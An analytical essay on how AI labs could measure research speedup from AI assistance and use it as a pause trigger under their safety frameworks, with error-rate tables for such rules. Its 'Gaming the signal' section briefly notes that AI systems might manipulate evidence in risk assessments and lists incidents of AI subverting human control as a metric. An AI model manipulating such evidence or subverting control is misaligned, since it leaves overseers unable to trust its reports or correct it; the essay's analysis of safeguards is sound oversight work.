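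Cotra considers the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She thinks it shows that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The assessment is much better evidence for the doubling than for the compounding. A company that doubled its pace once and stayed there would also have made two years of progress in one. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently. It also found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it isn't confident in this finding.

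thezvi was less surprised by the result than by how many people it surprised, including METR's own team. He points out that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. He takes METR's public argument to be the part of a stronger case that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That may be right, but readers can't test a case they haven't seen, and METR says the evidence it saw was itself open to several interpretations.

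Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as a success or a failure, while real work is messier. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks predicted. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so his argument doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate. But it weakens any inference that faster progress on the index means equally fast progress on real research.

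OpenAI reported in an update on its own research that, from March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

These gains are large, but the resulting speedup is smaller. For the researcher in the earlier example, who hands an eight-hour task to an agent, a 13% success rate gives a speedup of 0.95x, and a 35% success rate gives 1.2x. Researchers can do better by choosing the right tasks for agents and stepping in before the agents fail, so these figures aren't an estimate for OpenAI as a whole.

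METR accepts part of Naam's criticism, since it lists the index's focus on checkable tasks among the reasons its estimate could be too high. The summary that uncutnews reprinted also cites evidence that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world impact, which means the estimate could be too low.

### The need for a record of past models

A trial can produce a multiplier at a company founded last year, but METR's method needs a record of past models that is comparable throughout. When a new benchmark replaces one that has become too easy, the company has to score some old models on the new benchmark or make sure the two overlap. It also needs records of computing power and staff, because the scores alone can't show what caused a change.

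The dates have to be comparable too. Suppose a laboratory releases each model three months after its training ends and plots released models by release date. If it adds an unreleased model by the date its training ended, that model appears three months early relative to the others. If scores rise 20 points a year, the model looks 5 points further ahead of the trend than it is. Plotting every model by the date its training ended removes the error.

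Once a company has such a record, it doesn't need anyone to work without AI, and the old scores don't change if staff get out of practice at working unaided.

The main disadvantage is the delay. Suppose a laboratory used to gain 15 points a year and finishes a model every six weeks, with scores that typically fall 2 points above or below the trend line. The table shows how precisely the laboratory could measure its new pace.

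| Time since the change | Models | Margin of error, points a year | Smallest change in pace it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | ±22 | 2.5x |
| 6 months | 5 | ±10 | 1.7x |
| 12 months | 9 | ±4 | 1.3x |

After three months, the laboratory couldn't tell a doubling from no change. A year of models would let it detect a 1.4x rise if the old pace was well known. The real delay is longer, because the results of faster research have to go into a finished model before they can affect the scores.

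## Using a speedup as a signal to pause

If confirming that a company has sped up takes a year of model scores, the company will have trained a year's worth of better models by then. A threshold meant to trigger a pause therefore has to specify which speedup counts and how much evidence is enough. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met such a threshold.

### What the thresholds require

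Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for automated AI research that the company can meet in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI progress could go through a "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help. A sustained rate has to cover at least three generations of models.
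- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a normal year in which training compute grows 3x and algorithms become 3x as efficient, for a combined gain of 9x. Fitting two such years of progress into one would mean a gain of 81x. If compute still grew only 3x, algorithms would have to become 27x as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

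The policy's earlier wording described compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic clarified it in April after readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. With the exponents of 0.19 to 0.53 that convert a worker speedup into faster progress, doubling the pace of progress would take a worker speedup of 3.7x to 38x, far more than a doubling of productivity. A company testing this threshold with a trial would have to choose a trigger somewhere in that range, which is much wider than the trials' confidence intervals.

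OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Because an assistant adds staff instead of making staff faster, a serial speedup of less than 2x could be enough. One way to reach the "Critical" level is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A developer that used to gain 15 index points a year would meet Anthropic's condition at 30 points a year and OpenAI's Critical condition at about 75.

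The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a threshold for when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It doesn't specify how much faster, so two people with the same data could disagree about whether Google has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's policy does not require a pause at the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety plans. These include doing ambitious security research, keeping records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for threats, and systematically testing Claude's behavior. Anthropic also lists stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue,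 the least careful ones set the pace.

### Three versions of a prospectus

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a paragraph from the documents for Anthropic's share sale. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that, in the 2 November version, Anthropic also said it had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, and that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight.

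Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She based this on the assessment METR had published the day before. METR had found no clear bottleneck ahead, which bears on the policy's third condition.

The weakest part of Cotra's case is the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace, while METR compared it with a period that may have been unusually slow. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra was describing the situation about three months later, so this doesn't contradict her.

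On 10 November, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the day before. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

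Anthropic did not announce a pause, but said it was evaluating the implications and would report further. ETV Bharat reports that the analysis Sam McCandlish had promised a few days earlier was also meant to cover the company's position relative to its policy and new security measures. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's website.

Acting on a forecast makes sense when measurements arrive late, and Anthropic's policy allows for it. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted the forecasts that METR saw. An outsider therefore can't tell how often such a decision would be wrong, though that can be calculated for a rule based on a measured speedup.

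### The smallest speedup a trial can detect

A study's standard error can be calculated from its confidence interval. On a log scale, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so its width is 3.92 standard errors. In METR's early-2025 trial, the interval for the time ratio ran from 1.02 to 1.39:

(ln 1.39 − ln 1.02) ÷ 3.92 = 0.08

For the ten developers who returned for the second trial, METR gave an interval of 0.62 to 1.09. This implies a standard error of about 0.14, so chance typically moves the measured speedup up or down by about 15%.

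The power of a study is the probability that it finds a statistically significant effect when there really is one. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach it, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The first 1.96 make an average result significant, and another 0.84 are needed so that 80% of results clear the bar instead of half. The smallest speedup that a trial can reliably distinguish from 1x is therefore

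e^(2.8 × standard error)

This gives 1.25x for the first trial and 1.5x for the returning developers. The returning developers' measured speedup was 1.22x. If that were the true figure, a trial of the same size would produce a significant result only about 28% of the time.

Detecting a change between two readings is harder because both contain errors. Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.5x to 1.8x.

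- The rise on the log scale is ln(1.8 ÷ 1.5) = 0.18.
- The standard error of the difference must be at most 0.18 ÷ 2.8 = 0.065.
- If the two readings are equally precise, each needs a standard error of 0.065 ÷ √2 = 0.046.

The first trial had a standard error of 0.079 with 246 tasks. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a standard error of 0.046 would require 246 × (0.079 ÷ 0.046)², or roughly 730 tasks, for each reading. At two hours a task and $150 an hour, paying participants would cost about $220,000 per reading.

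Even 730 tasks may be too few. Pooling the two groups in METR's second trial gives a standard error of about 0.06 from more than 800 tasks, but the scaling above predicts 0.044. If standard errors are that much larger than predicted, each reading would need nearly 1,300 tasks.

The company would also need more developers, because AI helps some people more than others. Suppose the speedup varies between developers with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the log scale. With 16 developers, this variation alone contributes an error of 0.25 ÷ √16, or 0.06, which is more than the 0.046 allowed. More tasks from the same 16 people wouldn't reduce it. Using the same people for both readings would cancel much of this error, if they were all willing to come back.

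### How often a 2x rule is wrong

Suppose a company agrees to pause if a quarterly trial measures a worker speedup of 2x or more, and each trial has a standard error of 0.144. If the true speedup is 1.5x, the rule fires only when chance raises the reading by at least a third. That takes an error of

(ln 2 − ln 1.5) ÷ 0.144 = 2.0 standard errors,

which happens in about 2% of trials. Over two years, the company would run eight trials, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.977⁸, or 17%.

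If the true speedup is 2.2x, the rule should trigger, but it won't if chance lowers the measured speedup by more than about 9%. A 9% drop is only 0.66 standard errors, so this happens in about a quarter of trials.

| True speedup | Rule fires in one trial | Rule fires at least once in eight trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 1.5x | 2% | 17% |
| 1.75x | 18% | 79% |
| 2x | 50% | 99.6% |
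| 2.2x | 75% | Almost 100% |
| 2.5x | 94% | Almost 100% |

A true speedup of 1.75x will probably trigger the rule within two years, even if the speedup never increases. Whether that is a serious error depends on why the company chose 2x as the threshold. If nothing special happens at exactly 2x, pausing at 1.75x is a small mistake, and pausing at 1.25x would be a much worse one.

If the company raised the trigger to 2.15x, the chance of a false alarm over eight trials would fall from 17% to 5% at a true speedup of 1.5x. But each trial would then miss a true 2.2x speedup 43% of the time instead of 25%.

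These figures assume that the trials' errors are independent. If the same developers take part every quarter and AI happens to suit them unusually well, every reading will be too high. With errors shared across trials like this, the company would be less likely to ever see a false alarm, but if one came, the next trial would probably repeat it.

Roughly the same error rates apply to a threshold for measured progress. METR's 1.9x estimate for Anthropic has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which implies a standard error of about 0.16.

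### The effect of bias

The calculation so far assumes that the trial is right on average. In an earlier example, a developer withheld the tasks that AI helped with most, so the trial measured 1.05x when the true speedup was 1.35x, too low by a factor of about 1.3. With the same bias, a trial would measure 1.7x on average when the true speedup was 2.2x. The table shows how this bias affects the 2x rule.

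| Trial, with a true speedup of 2.2x | One trial misses | All eight trials miss |
|---|---|---|
| No bias, standard error 0.144 | 25% | Almost 0% |
| No bias, four times as many tasks | 9% | Almost 0% |
| Bias of 1.3, standard error 0.144 | 88% | 35% |
| Bias of 1.3, four times as many tasks | 99% | 92% |

Quadrupling the number of tasks makes the rule much more reliable if the readings are unbiased, but worse if they are biased, because they then cluster more tightly around a number that is too low and chance is less likely to push one above 2x. With the bias, the true speedup would have to reach 2.6x before the rule fired half the time.

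A survey, by contrast, can signal a pause when the true speedup is still below the threshold. Suppose staff overestimate their speedup by a factor of 1.49, as developers did in METR's first trial. If the true speedup is 1.5x, they will report about 2.2x on average. With 130 respondents, random error is small enough that a rule to pause at 2x would be triggered more than 99% of the time.

Reducing bias is therefore a better use of money than enlarging a biased study. A company that can estimate the bias, for example from a list of withheld tasks, can also lower the trigger to compensate. If it thinks its trials understate the speedup by a factor of 1.3, a trigger of about 1.5x corresponds to a true speedup of 2x.

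### One reading, two readings or two methods

A company could require more evidence than a single reading. It could require two consecutive trials to reach 2x, or two different methods, such as a trial and a comparison of model scores, to reach it in the same quarter. It could also average the two methods' results on the log scale. The table compares these rules, assuming all readings are unbiased and independent, each with a standard error of 0.144.

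| Rule | False alarm within two years, true speedup 1.5x | Average number of quarterly readings before it fires, true speedup 2.2x |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of 2x | 17% | 1.3 |
| Two readings of 2x in a row | 0.4% | 3.1 |
| Two methods both at 2x | 0.4% | 1.8 |
| Average of two methods at 2x | 2% | 1.2 |

Requiring two readings in a row nearly eliminates false alarms, but the rule fires 5.4 months later. At twice the normal pace, about 11 months of ordinary progress would occur in that time. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the next quarterly trial. If the company repeated the trial immediately whenever one reached 2x, it would get the same protection with about the same delay as requiring two methods to agree.

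Averaging the results of two methods is better in both respects than relying on one reading, because independent errors partly cancel. It takes more work, since the company has to run both methods every quarter.

If the trial reads too low by a factor of 1.3 and the survey too high by a factor of 1.49, a true speedup of 2.2x gives average readings of 1.7x and 3.3x. A rule that requires both methods to reach 2x then fires about 12% of the time, because the trial usually reads below 2x. Averaging the two readings on the log scale gives 2.4x, which is close to the truth, but only because the two biases happen to be of similar size. The survey's bias is a perception gap from 2025 and the trial's is a selection bias from an invented example, so they can't be relied on to cancel out.

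Model scores can rise faster for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and the cause seemed to be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such a change could trigger a rule based only on scores. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's speedup, and that staff did not agree on how much was due to AI. A trial provides evidence about the cause but not about the pace of progress, so a rule for Anthropic's threshold needs both trials and scores.

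A company deciding when to pause can use a different trigger for each of the two methods. It could require progress at twice the earlier pace and a worker speedup large enough to explain most of the increase, for example 4x. It should write both numbers down before it sees the data.

### The cost of being early and the cost of being late

The best trigger depends on which mistake costs more. Let P be the probability that the true speedup is above the threshold. If the company pauses and the speedup is below it, the cost is F, for false alarm. If it doesn't pause and the speedup is above it, the cost is L, for late. Pausing is the better choice when

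P × L > (1 − P) × F, or P > F ÷ (F + L).

If pausing too early and pausing too late are equally bad, the company should pause once it thinks the threshold has more likely than not been crossed. If pausing too late is nine times as bad, it should pause once that probability reaches 10%. The table converts these probabilities to readings from an unbiased trial with a standard error of 0.144, assuming the company has no other evidence about the speedup.

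| Cost of being late, relative to a false alarm | Pause if the probability exceeds | Trigger reading |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2x |
| 3 times | 25% | 1.8x |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.7x |

A false alarm would be expensive. In its 10 November filing, Anthropic disclosed $70.7 billion in purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer. If half of that supported research and a three-month pause left it all idle, the company would waste about $8.8 billion. The true loss would probably be lower, because the company could use some of the chips to serve customers or do safety research. A more precise trial would cost $220,000, which is less than two minutes' worth of the commitments.

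A false alarm causes other problems. If competitors don't pause, they gain an advantage, which is Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone. And if the company pauses and then finds that the speedup was only 1.5x, its staff and investors may resist the next alarm, which could be real.

The harm from pausing too late is harder to put in dollars. A company moving at twice the normal pace makes six months of ordinary progress in each quarter it waits, while its safety work may not be moving any faster. UA.News reports that in the 2 November version of the prospectus, Anthropic warned that AI could speed up its models' development faster than the company can build and test safety and security measures for them. Amodei argued in September that the industry should slow down to gain time for such work. A company can undo a pause by resuming training, but it may not be able to undo the theft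 or misuse of a model it wasn't ready to protect. This is a good reason to set the trigger below the threshold.

A lower trigger would cause more false alarms, though. With a trigger of 1.7x and a steady true speedup of 1.5x, about one trial in five would cause a false alarm, and the company would probably have at least one within two years. A full pause each time would be hard to sustain. A company could instead match its response to the strength of the evidence. After a reading of 1.7x, it might repeat the trial within weeks and bring in an outside evaluator, and after a confirmed 2x, it might delay its next large training run. Anthropic writes in its policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses may be sensible, but the July version contains none for this purpose.

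### Gaming the signal

Once a measured speedup can pause a company's work, the people who measure it have reasons to influence the result. The simplest method is to repeat any trial that would trigger a pause and report the second result instead. If the true speedup is 2.2x, this raises the chance of avoiding a pause from 25% to 44%, even if both trials are honest. Repeating a trial is reasonable when the company has committed to it in advance as a confirmation rule, but misleading when the company repeats only the trials whose results it dislikes and doesn't publish those results.

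Analysts can also choose among defensible methods after seeing the results. Brinsa reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on an assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and that METR found most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A company with that range could report a result above or below 2x without falsifying anything. It could also influence the baseline, since the fastest sustained pace depends on which three generations of models it counts.

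Participants could lower the measured speedup without anyone telling them to. Staff in a trial know when they are using AI, so someone who wants to avoid a pause could work a little more slowly with it. If each participant took 15% longer on AI-allowed tasks, a true speedup of 2.2x would be measured as 1.9x.

A company selling shares may want to show investors that its research is accelerating, but investors can sue if the prospectus leaves out serious risks. This may be why Anthropic's clearest statement about its threshold appeared in a share filing. A company might therefore report different levels of confidence to different audiences, so comparing its documents, as Zinner did, is a useful check.

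AI systems could also distort the measurement. Anthropic warns in its policy that by the time a company reaches this threshold, AI may do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and may be able to manipulate evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence in that case. Anthropic uses its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads, so this concern already applies to a measure it publishes.

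Several precautions would make the trigger harder to game. A company could publish its rule, baseline and method of analysis before the first measurement, and then publish every result. It could let an outside evaluator choose participants at random from the staff list and hold the raw data. The evaluator would need the right to announce that the trigger had been reached. At Anthropic, METR had the right to announce its overall conclusions but not the evidence behind them.

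It also helps to track several measures that are hard to distort all at once. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. Companies already record their spending for other purposes, and auditors can check it. None of these measures converts directly into a speedup. But if a company reported a steady 1.5x speedup while its spending on AI agents rose tenfold and its researchers almost stopped writing code, outsiders would have reason to question that figure.

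Chan and colleagues also want to know whether AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, and whether people can still oversee the work as it accelerates. A pause is meant to give safety work time to catch up, so a 2x speedup in capabilities research is more alarming if safety work has not sped up. A company could track oversight using its existing records, for example by measuring the share of code changes that a person reviews.
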